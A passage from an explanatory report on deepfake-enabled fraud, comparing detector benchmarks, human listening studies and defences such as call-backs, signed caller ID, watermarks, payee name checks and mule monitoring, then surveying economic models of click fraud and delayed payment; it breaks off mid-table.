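The company BitMind tries to make such updates routine. It pays outside developers to compete, some building detectors and others producing fakes that get past them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026), who work for BitMind, tested three successive versions of its detector on videos from recent generators. The AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.936 for the April 2026 version. The later versions had trained on output from those generators, so the increase measures how well the company catches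 up with new generators.

In a second test, Miyachi and Uys ran the April version on 17,039 fake videos made more than two months after BitMind froze it. It flagged 80% of them, with no decline over the three weeks of the test. This is good evidence that a regularly updated detector can stay useful for at least a few months. But the set contained no genuine videos, so the test could not measure the false-positive rate.

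The same detector did less well on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. At its normal threshold, it caught 58% of the fake videos and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine ones. With false positives held at 1%, it caught 24% of the fakes. The collection is now mostly of historical interest. Open-source detectors' AUC was 45% to 50% lower on it than on older academic tests, an early sign that laboratory scores did not carry over to real cases.

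### Five products on the same pictures

Buyers have few independent comparisons of commercial detection products. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five services on the same 100 deliberately difficult still images, 79 of which were fake.

| Service | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 | 0.98 |
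| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 | 0.70 |

Some of this wide range comes from the choice of threshold. TruthScan and Hive ranked the images about as well as Reality Defender did, but they missed most of the fakes because few scored above 0.5, the cut-off that Deshmukh and colleagues applied to every service. A customer who lowered the cut-off would catch more fakes, but 21 genuine images are too few to judge how many false alarms that would cause. Even a service that flagged none of the 21 could have a true false-positive rate above 10%. The test covered only still pictures, so it provides little evidence about voices or live calls.

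### Can people tell?

People recognise fake voices no better than a mediocre software detector does. According to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners now recognise 71.2% of fake clips, almost the same as the 72.9% in earlier testing, but they correctly accept only 64.1% of genuine clips, down from 72.7%. They have become worse at telling the two apart, because if they were only more suspicious, they should also have caught more fakes. Voices from commercial services and from systems built like language models were the hardest to judge, with accuracy between 61% and 66%.

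Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, gave 47 people the harder task of marking the parts of each clip that sounded artificial. Participants did worse than chance on entirely synthetic clips. The scoring probably exaggerates the failure, because it divided each clip into segments a fifth of a second long and counted every unmarked one as a miss. Someone who recognised a fake but marked only one suspicious word would have scored badly. The more useful finding is that overall accuracy was no different between participants warned that a malicious group was targeting users and those told they were evaluating a promising new technology.

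Viewers also struggled. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 225 people, who were right 54.7% of the time, barely better than the 54.5% they would have scored by calling every clip fake. They missed more than half the fakes and mistook a third of the genuine clips for fakes. The 13 specialists among them did no better than the students.

In all these experiments, people judged strangers at their leisure and knew that their task was to spot fakes. A grandmother who gets a call for help knows her grandson's voice well, but she is frightened and isn't listening for flaws. It is unclear whether her familiarity with his voice helps more than her fear and inattention hurt, and none of the experiments tested this.

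### Is the contest unwinnable?

Some researchers argue that detectors must lose in the end. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, give a short proof for images that applies equally to sound. Let r(x) be the probability of a particular item x among genuine items, f(x) its probability among fakes, and w the share of all items that are genuine. The best possible detector labels each item with whichever origin is more likely, so its accuracy is the sum over all items of

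max{w r(x), (1 − w) f(x)}.

If the generator reproduces the genuine distribution exactly, f(x) equals r(x) for every x, and the sum is the larger of w and 1 − w. The detector then cannot do better than always giving the more common answer.

The mathematics is sound, but everything depends on the word "exactly". As long as the two distributions differ, some detector beats chance. How much better it can do depends on the distance between them. Let D be the largest gap between the probability that a fake falls in some set of items and the probability that a genuine item does. A detector's flagged items are one such set, so for every possible detector

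true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ D.

If D were 0.1, no detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch more than 11% of fakes. For the videos in Liu and colleagues' test, D is at least about 0.3, so the best result, 14.1%, is not close to the limit, and better detectors remain possible in principle. This lower bound on D comes from another of their detectors, which caught 73.9% of the fakes while flagging 43.9% of the genuine clips, a setting that is useless in practice.

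The argument also assumes that the detector judges a single item. A long call provides more evidence than a short clip, because small differences add up. But compression that affects genuine and fake items alike can only bring the two distributions closer together, so a generator might be detectable in a studio recording and undetectable over a poor line. The proof also covers only the content, not watermarks, provenance records or caller authentication, which rely on other information.

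The proof doesn't address whether generators will ever match reality exactly. Aczel and colleagues' experiments suggest that they don't yet. They trained image generators on 19 collections of tiny pictures, and a detector fine-tuned on each generator's output was nearly perfect in most cases. Fakes were even easier to detect in larger pictures.

However, an offender only needs a generator whose flaws are missing from the training data of the bank's detector, and the voice tests show that such generators already exist. Detection can therefore fail repeatedly in practice even if it never reaches the theoretical limit. How often it fails depends on how quickly the detector's owner retrains it, which depends as much on the owner's budget as on the mathematics.

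### A million calls

In the earlier example of a million calls, 100 of them fraudulent, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% raised 9,999 false alarms. If it caught 14 of the frauds instead of 90, it would raise the same number of false alarms, because these come only from genuine calls, and only one alarm in 715 would be right. Even if it caught all 100 frauds, 99% of its alarms would be false.

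If each false alarm again costs the bank £10, acting on the alarms is worthwhile when the bank's average loss per fraud exceeds £10 times the number of false alarms per fraud caught.

| Detector | Frauds caught | False alarms | Correct alarms | Loss per fraud above which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 1% false positives | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | £1,111 |
| Catches 14%, 1% false positives | 14 | 9,999 | 0.14% | £7,142 |
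| Equal error rate of 0.14%, Neural Defend's figure for ASVspoof 5 | 100 | 1,400 | 6.7% | £140 |
| Equal error rate of 28.98%, the best in Sharma and Wang | 71 | 289,771 | 0.02% | £40,801 |

The 14% comes from recirculated video and the last two rows from laboratory recordings, so these are illustrations, not forecasts for any telephone network. They show how much the false-positive rate matters. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 frauds can wrongly flag only 90 genuine calls, or about one in 11,000, if half its alarms are to be right. None of the tests described above shows a false-positive rate close to that.

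Checking fewer calls is easier than building such a detector. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, calculate that a defence as accurate as the first detector in the table would be right in 47.6% of its interventions if one interaction in 100 were an attack, instead of one in 10,000. They suggest limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. A bank, for example, could run its detector only when a call leads to a large payment to a new recipient. More false alarms are also acceptable when each one leads to a quick call back before a £50,000 transfer than when it cuts off someone's call to their mother.

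### Synthetic speech can be honest, and real speech can lie

Even a perfect detector might not prevent much fraud. Ho and colleagues point out that the alarm may come after the victim has paid, that the victim may ignore it, or that there may be no easy way to check the caller's story. They propose that researchers test whole conversations and measure how often a defence stops the payment, compared with having no defence, and how long before the victim's decision the warning arrives. They have not yet tested any defence this way.

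More fundamentally, the detectors test whether a voice is synthetic, not whether the caller is dishonest. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports that when Resemble AI tested its own voice detector on 10,240 clips, accuracy on malicious and harmless sentences differed by less than two percentage points. The company presents this as an advantage, since a telephone network could screen calls without analysing what people say. But the detector would also be about as likely to flag a clinic's automated appointment reminder as a cloned voice of someone's grandson begging for bail money. As more businesses use synthetic voices for ordinary calls, an alert will be weaker evidence of fraud, even if the detector's accuracy doesn't change.

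Conversely, plenty of fraud involves no synthetic media. Blocking cloned voices would make it much harder to imitate a particular relative or executive, but it would not stop a caller who claims, in his own voice, to be from the bank's fraud department.

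## What can be checked instead of the voice or face?

Authentication tests whether people can prove who they are, ideally with something that a recording of them doesn't contain, such as a private memory, control of a telephone number or a cryptographic key. Deepfake detection tests only whether a voice or face is fake, so an impostor posing as a bank employee can pass it by using his own voice. He would still fail authentication if the customer called the bank's number, because he couldn't answer the call.

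The difference between fake and genuine recordings limits how well any detector can work, and better generators shrink it. But an offender's chance of guessing a random six-digit code stays at one in a million however good the fake voice is. Voiceprints lack this protection because they authenticate customers by their voice, which the generator copies. UK Finance still calls voice biometrics an effective tool. Losses to unauthorised fraud through telephone banking fell 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, but this doesn't show that voiceprints withstand cloning, because fewer people now bank by telephone.

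AI can weaken other kinds of authentication indirectly, by helping offenders research the answers to security questions or talk victims into revealing codes. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss per card fraud case, which fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. But criminals persuade customers to read the codes out. The number of cases has roughly doubled since 2016, and total card losses have hardly changed.

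A check also protects only the people who use it. Suppose that a share a of targets carry out a check, and that an impostor passes it with probability g. The check then blocks a share

a(1 − g)

of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This takes the place of the detection rate in the payoff formula. Attempts that cost five cents stopped paying only when defences blocked 98.75% of them, so even with an unbeatable check, almost 99 targets in 100 would have to use it. A company can get close to that by making the check compulsory. Advice to grandparents probably can't.

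### Calling back and asking questions

A person who receives a request for money can check it by calling back. They end the conversation, find the supposed caller's number independently, for instance on a bank card or in the company directory, and dial it. This works because making the bank's number appear on a victim's screen doesn't let an offender receive calls to that number, which is much harder to do. The check fails if the victim dials a number the caller supplied, or if the offender has taken over the real person's telephone account.

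The evidence that call-backs work comes mostly from individual cases, such as Arup's, where an enquiry to headquarters exposed the fraud after 15 transfers. But call-backs are cheap enough to be worth making even when few requests are fraudulent. UK Finance puts the average loss from fraud by fake chief executives at just over £28,000. If a call-back takes five minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour, it costs £2.50. Assuming that it always exposes a fraud, it is worth making when more than about one request in 11,200 is fraudulent. That could justify calling back about every change of bank details, though not about every invoice. Families face a different drawback, because someone may have to hang up on a grandson who really is in trouble.

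Someone who receives a suspicious call can check the caller's identity without hanging up by asking a question that only the real person could answer. In 2024 someone imitating Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, telephoned one of the company's executives. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, and the caller wanted help with an urgent, confidential transaction. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that the call ended abruptly.

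Asking which book Vigna had recommended was a good check because the answer was recent, trivial and unlikely to be online. A mother's maiden name would have been much worse. But an offender who had read Vigna's messages might still have known the title, and an honest caller can forget what he recommended last week. Families can agree on a code word instead, but they have to remember it when they are frightened.

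The Ferrari executive questioned the caller only because he had noticed a slightly mechanical intonation, so he had in effect detected the fake before he checked it. A better clone might have given him no reason to ask. It is safer to verify every urgent demand for money and every request to change account details, however convincing the person sounds. Ho and colleagues describe a 2026 case in Japan in which a job applicant suspected of using a deepfake withdrew when the employer required him to attend in person. If an employer requires this of every applicant, the check doesn't depend on someone first suspecting a deepfake.

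### Two people to approve a payment

Companies can also require two employees to approve large payments. If an offender has a 10% chance of fooling each of them and the two judge independently, the chance of fooling both is 1%. But colleagues often hear the same story. If each is fooled with probability x and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance of fooling both is

x² + ρx(1 − x).

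If each approver has a 10% chance of being fooled and the correlation between them is 0.5, the chance that both are fooled is 5.5%, so the second approver removes less than half of the risk. Offenders who can fill a video meeting with fake colleagues can invite both approvers. The second approver adds much more protection by staying out of the meeting and calling the supposed requester back. Signing based only on the first approver's paperwork adds almost no protection.

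Dual approval takes up another employee's time and makes some payments late. UK Finance's data don't show which victims used it, so it is unknown whether it contributed to the fall in British losses from executive impersonation. Firms have a particular reason to rely on their own controls because, as UK Finance notes, they regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder for the bank to spot.

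### Signed caller identity

Telephone companies can do some of the authentication before anyone answers. In the United States they use the STIR/SHAKEN technical standards, which are meant to stop spoofing, the display of a false caller number. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the process in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature with a public key and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

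TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the share of robocalls (automated calls) at each grade, based on calls received by hundreds of telephone companies that use its software.

| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Robocalls, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The customer's identity and right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | The customer's identity only | 3.8% |
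| C | Neither, as with many calls from abroad | 7.8% |
| All calls | | 3.2% |

On these figures, a grade A call is half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. That helps blocking software but does little to reassure the person answering, especially since many robocalls are legal and many frauds begin with a human caller.

Many calls also arrive without a signature. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based telephone networks, and a call loses its signature if it crosses an older link. TNS, another supplier to telephone companies, found that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers in 2025 was signed and verified. In TransNexus' wider sample, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, a record high.

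Wrong grades are a more serious problem, because they make false numbers look genuine. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given grade A to 3,978 spoofed calls carrying a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that it was entitled to the numbers it used. The best evidence on how STIR/SHAKEN handles impersonation in particular is also unfavorable. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had grade A or B.

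Figures from Numeracle and TransNexus don't support treating grade A as proof that a caller is honest. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have grade A. In TransNexus' data, 33.8% of all calls do. If these figures were comparable, grade A would make a call slightly more suspicious, but they come from different samples, and TransNexus' own robocall rates suggest the opposite.

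Signing calls under STIR/SHAKEN has not reduced the number of robocalls, according to work cited in *Robocalls* (2026). *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports a record 5.5 billion robocalls in October 2022, after the FCC had made signing compulsory. But the total is a crude test of signing, because STIR/SHAKEN doesn't stop people from making robocalls from numbers they are entitled to use. Signatures also help investigators trace a call to the company that let it onto the network.

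Grading can also harm honest callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, fears that telephone companies will give its users grade C and that their calls will then be blocked or labelled as spam.

Engineers have proposed ways around the older links. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes sending the signature separately over the internet. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* proposes a challenge-and-response check of the displayed number that works across all types of telephone network. The FCC's proposals of May 2026 focus mainly on incorrectly assigned grades. They would require companies to verify a customer's right to a number before giving grade A, and to look more closely at the firms whose calls they carry. In November the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, *Fed up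 with robocalls?*, 2026).

Even perfect caller ID authentication would verify only the number. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to say "I've lost my phone, I'm borrowing a friend's" can call from a correctly registered number, and the call would rightly receive grade A.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a pattern that an AI company's software adds to synthetic speech or pictures, which people can't notice but a decoder can detect. A provenance record is signed information about a file's origin, which the camera or software attaches when it creates the file. Both would make detection easier if every generator used them and nobody removed them.

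Offenders can avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that doesn't add them, including open software that they run themselves. Suppose that 60% of fraudulent clips came from tools that add watermarks, and that 80% of those watermarks survived. A platform scanning for watermarks would catch 48% of fraudulent clips, but only until offenders noticed and changed tools. Watermarks should work best against careless offenders, and their value will fall as more platforms act on them.

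Offenders can also remove the marks. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) cites tests in which passing speech through voice-conversion software erased the watermarks of five systems, even when the software only recreated the same speaker's voice. Other attacks replaced a genuine watermark with a forged one almost every time. *KeyBound* (2026) presents a stronger design that needs a secret key to read the mark and rejects marks copied from another recording. Its designers concede that a determined attacker can still strip the mark and leave the sound intact. Removing a provenance record takes less skill. Ho and colleagues point out that re-encoding the file or recording the screen is enough.

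Watermarks may make ordinary detectors worse. *The Watermark Shortcut* argues that a detector trained on watermarked fakes can learn to recognise the watermark instead of the fake speech itself. Such a detector would do very well in testing but miss fakes from tools that don't add a watermark.

Marking content causes honest users little trouble, but acting on the marks could cause them more. Watermarks would also flag honest synthetic speech, and a genuine family video might have no provenance record because it was filmed on an old phone. Provenance is more useful when the honest party can promise to provide it every time. If a bank signed all its adverts, a platform could reject any unsigned advert that used the bank's name, without deciding whether it was fake. Better generators wouldn't weaken this form of authentication.

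### The name on the account

Confirmation of Payee is a British check on where the money is going. When a customer enters the recipient's name and account details, the customer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name belongs to that account, then shows the customer whether it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. The quality of a cloned voice doesn't affect the comparison, though it may affect whether the customer takes notice of the result.

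UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups. In "malicious redirection", which includes fake invoices and impersonation of banks, police and executives, the victim intends to pay a genuine person or organisation, but the money goes to an offender's account. In "malicious payee" fraud, which includes investment scams, the money reaches the intended recipient, but that recipient is dishonest. A name check can expose a redirected payment, but it will probably show a match for a bogus trading firm whose account is in the firm's own name.

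Losses have shifted as this would predict. Redirection accounted for more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025, while malicious-payee losses rose 35% in 2025. UK Finance says name checks and payment warnings may help against redirection. But banks were also running public campaigns and improving their monitoring during those years, so it's unclear how much of the fall in redirection's share is due to name checks.

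Offenders can get around the name check by explaining the mismatch in advance, for example by saying that the "safe account" is in a colleague's name. They can also use a mule account whose name fits the story. Honest customers also get warnings about harmless mismatches, such as when they pay a plumber whose account is in his own name rather than the business's. Each false warning takes only a moment to dismiss, but customers who see enough of them may stop reading the warnings.

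### What banks monitor

Banks also run software that examines the payment itself. It may check whether the amount is unusual, whether the recipient is new and whether the customer is using a familiar device. BioCatch's software also looks for anomalies in how customers behave while logged in, even if their passwords are correct.

UK Finance's best-known figure on results is that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. It doesn't print the formula, but the numbers fit

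prevented ÷ (prevented + lost) = £1.68bn ÷ (£1.68bn + £0.70bn) ≈ 0.70.

This ratio can rise while banks stop less money. In online, mobile and telephone banking, the amount they stopped fell from £265 million in 2024 to £240 million in 2025, but the ratio rose from 65% to 70% because losses fell faster. The ratio also depends on how banks count repeated attempts. If a thief tries to spend £100 on a stolen card, fails four times and succeeds on the fifth, counting every attempt gives a prevention rate of 80%, even though the thief got the £100.

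More importantly, the 70p figure excludes APP fraud, in which customers make the payments themselves, so it doesn't show how well banks protect most victims of impersonation. UK Finance publishes no equivalent figure for APP fraud.

There are good reasons to expect worse results with APP fraud. When a thief uses stolen login details, the bank may see a new device in an unusual place, and it can ask the customer whether the payment is genuine. In APP fraud, the real customer uses their usual phone, enters the right passcode and confirms the payment. The bank has correctly authenticated its customer, but it needs to authenticate the person asking for the money, who has no contact with the bank.

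An offender who knows which warning the bank will show can also explain it away beforehand and coach the customer to give an innocent answer to questions about the payment. Criminals posing as police sometimes ask the victim to join an undercover investigation of a bank branch, which gives the victim a reason to distrust staff who might step in. UK Finance says victims of investment scams are likely to pay despite warnings if they believe in the recipient. These scams also tend to start with small payments, so the recipient is no longer new when the large ones come. Romance scams average 9.7 payments each.

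Someone outside the scam can sometimes stop it. The Banking Protocol, a British scheme, trains branch staff to recognise customers who may be victims and to call the police. UK Finance says the scheme prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025 through about 12,000 emergency calls, or roughly £4,900 per call. But only about 1% of APP payments go through branches. For the rest, banks need other clues, and British mobile networks now send them some in real time through a scheme called Scams Signal. If a customer is on a long call while paying a new recipient, the bank has reason to check the payment, however real the caller's voice sounds.

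### Watching the receiving account

The receiving bank has an advantage over the victim's bank. Each victim may make only one suspicious payment, but a mule account may collect from several, and coaching the victims doesn't hide that pattern. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) therefore argues that banks should judge accounts by their links and the order of their payments, rather than by single transfers or monthly averages. The study uses Indian data covering about 400 million transactions, with 2,683 confirmed mules among 96,091 labelled accounts. Its software estimates the probability that an account belongs to a mule, based on which accounts it has dealt with and when.

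False alarms remain a problem. On Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, customers contest about 300 transactions in every million, and banks accept only 56 of those as fraud, according to *PixSim* (2026). These figures leave out unreported cases, but they suggest that fraudulent payments are even rarer than the 100 in a million assumed earlier for calls. Many banks rely on simple rules, such as raising an alert when an account pays more than a set number of new recipients within a few days. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes the trade-off between missed mules and false alarms. A false alarm can be worse here than on a telephone call, because an innocent customer may lose access to wages and rent money.

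Mules also behave like ordinary customers at first. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded the disruption of 12,438 mules in 2025, but the effect is hard to judge without knowing how many there were or how quickly offenders replaced them. Better deepfake generators may make mules easier to replace, since BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin report that criminals are using deepfakes to pass identity checks when opening accounts.

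Banks also have very little time to stop stolen money. In one Brazilian case used to calibrate *PixSim*, the median delay before the money left the first account was three minutes, so an analyst who opens the alert hours later will be too late. Unless banks delay payments, the receiving bank must assess the account before the victim's money arrives.

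## What do economic models of click fraud say about detection and payment?

Economists have modelled how detection and payment interact in click fraud, in which people or software click on adverts with no interest in the products. An online advertising network often has weeks to look for fraud before it pays anyone, whereas stolen money can leave a mule account within minutes. Click fraud also differs from impersonation fraud in its victims, which are companies that lose a little money at a time. The comparison is useful because the network earns money from the fraud it is supposed to stop.

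### Who gains from a false click?

In pay-per-click advertising, a company bids for a search term, sets a budget and pays an advertising network each time someone clicks on its advert. The network shows adverts beside search results and on other people's websites. It gives the owners of those sites, known as publishers, a share of what the advertiser pays.

A publisher can therefore make money by clicking on the adverts on its own site. In *Online Advertising Fraud*, a chapter written with Google's ad quality team, Daswani, Mysen and colleagues (2008) calculated that someone who earns ten cents a click and clicks every ten seconds makes $36 an hour. Even one cent every 20 seconds comes to $1.80 an hour, enough to attract workers in some poor countries. Using software instead avoids wages, and renting a hijacked computer to run it cost only cents a week.

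An advertiser can also gain by clicking on a competitor's advert until the competitor's budget runs out. The advertiser's own advert then faces less competition for the best position.

An ad network earns a share of what advertisers pay for every false click it fails to detect. Wilbur and Zhu, in *Click Fraud* (2009), quote Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, on "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". He reasoned that advertisers would notice the bad clicks and pay less. A year earlier, Google's finance chief, George Reyes, had warned that click fraud could threaten the company's business model.

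### Competition between networks

Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, modelled a market of publishers, advertising networks and advertisers, and concluded that networks have a reason to fight fraud aggressively. In a talk of the same title about the model, Weis explained that better filtering gives a network an advantage over its competitors. He worked for Google, which had an interest in that conclusion.

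A simple example shows how filtering out fake clicks could help an ad network attract publishers. Suppose a network delivers 800 genuine clicks and 200 fake ones, and advertisers value a genuine click at $1. If they know the share of fakes, they will pay 80 cents a click, or $800 in total. The network keeps 30% and passes on $560, of which $112 goes to fraudulent publishers and $448 to honest ones. A second network with the same traffic filters out all the fakes and charges $1 a click, so it also collects $800. After the same 30% cut, its honest publishers get the full $560. That is 25% more than honest publishers get on the first network, so they have a reason to switch.

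The example depends on advertisers knowing which network filters better. If they can't tell, they will pay both networks the average value of a charged click, about 89 cents. The careful network then collects $711 and the careless one $889, so filtering puts a network at a competitive disadvantage.

*A game of clicks* models two networks that compete for publishers, each choosing how well to filter fraudulent clicks and how much revenue to share. A network with a weak filter might keep its publishers by giving them a larger share.

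### Can advertisers simply bid less?

Wilbur and Zhu tested Schmidt's argument with a model of two advertisers competing for one position on a single search engine. The higher bidder wins the position, pays the lower bid for each click, and sets a limit on how many clicks it will pay for. If it reaches that limit, the other advertiser takes over the position and, in the model, pays nothing.

Let Δ be what the lower bidder would gain from holding the position for a whole week, n the number of genuine clicks and r the number of fake ones. If both advertisers know r, the lower bidder offers

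Δ/(n + r)

per click. The winner pays that price for n + r clicks, so the search engine earns Δ however many clicks are fake. If Δ is $1,000 and there are 800 genuine clicks, the bid is $1.25. Adding 200 fake clicks reduces it to $1.00, and the search engine earns $1,000 either way. Schmidt was right in this case, although the search engine's profit may fall if it pays more to the publishers responsible for the fake clicks.

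The result changes if advertisers don't know how many fake clicks to expect. For example, there might be none in three weeks out of four and 800 in the other, which still averages 200 a week.

| Fake clicks | Lower bid per click | Search engine's average weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | $1,000 |
| 200 every week | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| 200 on average, equally matched advertisers | $0.94 | $750 |
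| 200 on average, one advertiser values the position far more | $1.09 | $1,094 |

Two equally matched advertisers each protect themselves by paying for no more than 800 clicks. In a bad week, the winning bidder reaches that limit halfway through, and the loser gets the rest of the week for free. This makes winning less attractive, so both bid less.

A company bidding on its own brand name might gain so much from the top position that it sets no spending limit. Its weaker competitor would set one if it won, which would cap its losses in bad weeks and allow it to bid $1.09. The brand owner then pays $1.09 for every click, including the fake ones. A search engine that cares only about revenue would therefore fight fraud hard where advertisers are closely matched and less hard where one dominates.

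Wilbur and Zhu doubted that competition would solve the problem. A search engine can't prove how well it detects fraud without showing cheats how to avoid detection. Advertisers that profit from their clicks will also tend to buy from every search engine, even if they bid less on some. Wilbur and Zhu proposed a neutral auditor that could inspect the filters in confidence. The auditor would let advertisers find out which search engine has the better filter, which is the information that the competition argument needs, so the two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

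They also suggested letting advertisers bid separately for each website. A publisher that gets a share of the advertiser's price has some reason not to lower that price with fake clicks, but the reason is weak when thousands of sites share the same price. With separate bids, each publisher would bear the full effect of its cheating.

### Paying partners late

A network could also try to fine cheats. Atkinson (2024) gives the standard fine as the harm divided by the probability of detection. But the network may well be unable to collect the fine from a small website operating under a false name.

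Edelman (2009), in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, proposed withholding money from cheats instead of trying to recover it later. He studied affiliate marketing, in which merchants pay partners a commission for sending them customers. Some partners cheat by claiming commission on customers who never clicked on their links. In his model, the merchant can't tell honest partners from dishonest ones at first but may learn to over time. The merchant chooses how long to wait before paying.

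In *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* (2008), Edelman wrote that a merchant that caught a cheat usually withheld the current month's commission but treated earlier payments as lost. Delaying payment gives the merchant more time to detect fraud before paying, and he suggested that a 50% chance of catching a cheat in one month might rise to 80% in three. A longer delay also means that the cheat has more unpaid commission to lose.

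Suppose a cheat spends $300 on internet traffic to generate $1,000 in false commission. With a 50% chance of getting caught before payday, he expects to receive $500 and make a profit of $200. If the merchant keeps the same detector but waits two more months to pay, and the chance of catching him rises to 80%, the cheat expects to receive $200 and lose $100. An honest partner owed $1,000 loses only the interest during those two months, about $20 at 1% a month, and the merchant can add that to the payment.

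More generally, let h be the chance of catching a cheat in any one month, t the delay in months, W the false commission and c what the cheat spends to obtain it. If h stays constant, cheating stops paying when

(1 − h)ᵗW < c.

The table shows the delay needed for a commission of $1,000.

| Chance of catching a cheat each month | Delay needed if cheating costs $300 | Delay needed if cheating costs $50 |
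|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 30% | 3.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 10% | 11.4 months | 28.4 months |

Delaying payment longer can therefore make up for a weaker detector, but the delay soon becomes impractical if the detector is poor and cheating costs little. Compensating an honest partner for a 3.4-month delay would add about 3% to the payment, while a 28-month delay would add about a third. Edelman recognised that cheats with unusually high profit margins would be hard to deter.

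Assuming a constant chance of detection is also optimistic, because the merchant probably catches the easiest cheats first. At a constant 50% a month, the merchant would catch 87.5% of cheats within three months, more than the 80% in Edelman's example. If some cheats behave exactly like honest partners, no payment delay will expose them.

A longer delay also makes an honest partner more likely to lose the payment to a false accusation. If the merchant wrongly accuses 1% of honest partners each month, an honest partner has about a 3% chance of losing the whole $1,000 during a 3.4-month delay. The expected loss is $33, about the same as the lost interest. A merchant that keeps the money it withholds also has a reason to accuse partners too readily.

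Edelman estimated that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of its fraud, without reducing its profit, by choosing the best payment delay. The estimate is not based on a trial.

Payment terms varied widely in 2008. Amazon paid its partners about 60 days after the end of the month, while the affiliate network LinkShare paid weekly. Clickbooth normally paid in the middle of the following month but offered weekly payment to partners earning more than $5,000 a week. Paying high earners sooner helps successful cheats unless the network has other reasons to trust those partners. Edelman thought newcomers should wait longest.

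A merchant can also deter cheats by building a reputation for catching them. Several of Edelman's clients began with an intensive search for cheats and later found that few new cheats targeted them. But he expected such cheats to move elsewhere, which would displace fraud rather than reduce it.

### Who pays for a missed click?

*Can Payment-per-Click Induce Improvements in Click Fraud Identification Technologies?* (2015) examines whether paying by the click might also push networks to improve their detectors. That should depend on who bears the cost of fraudulent clicks the detectors miss. According to Wilbur and Zhu, search engines normally refund advertisers who present evidence of fraud that the search engine missed.

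Suppose that an advertiser pays $1 for a fake click, and the network keeps 30 cents and gives the publisher 70. If the advertiser proves the fraud, the network refunds the whole dollar, but the publisher may already have its 70 cents. Let a be the chance that the advertiser can prove it. The network's expected gain from missing the click is

0.30(1 − a) − 0.70a = 0.30 − a,

in dollars. Missing fake clicks stops paying once advertisers can prove more than 30% of them.

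Paying publishers late can deter cheats, but it also weakens the network's incentive to look for them. If the network refunds the advertiser before paying the publisher, it withholds the publisher's 70 cents and loses only its own 30. Missing a fake click then never leaves the network worse off than catching it, unless it also pays a penalty or loses customers.

### Stricter detection and higher pay

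*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models an ad network that chooses its detection settings and its payments together. Some publishers are honest, and others mix genuine clicks with fake ones. The network exempts well-known publishers from checks and labels the rest as honest or suspicious, sometimes wrongly.

The network first decides, for each label, how strict to make the detector and how much to pay per click. Honest publishers then decide whether to join, and dishonest ones decide how many fake clicks to produce. Finally, advertisers adjust what they pay based on the share of charged clicks that are genuine. They can judge the network's traffic as a whole but not each publisher's, so they can't punish individual dishonest publishers with lower bids.

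A dishonest publisher's best number of fake clicks is

x = p(1 − s(1 + w))/2c.

Here p is the pay per click, s is the share of fake clicks that the detector catches, w is the penalty for each one caught, as a fraction of the pay, and c measures how expensive fake clicks are to produce. Higher pay and cheaper fraud increase cheating, while stricter detection and larger penalties reduce it.

According to this formula, cheating stops completely when s reaches 1/(1 + w). If the penalty is 5% of the pay, the detector has to catch 95% of fake clicks. If the penalty equals the pay, catching half is enough. If the publisher can't be made to pay a penalty, the detector has to catch all of them, because the first few fake clicks cost almost nothing to produce.

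Chen and colleagues found that a network with a better detector may need to pay publishers more, even though paying them less might seem to discourage cheating further. They work through two examples that differ only in detector quality. In the table, a genuine click is worth 2 to advertisers, and the false-positive rates and total number of fake clicks follow from the model's formulas.

| | Weaker detector | Better detector |
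|---|---|---|
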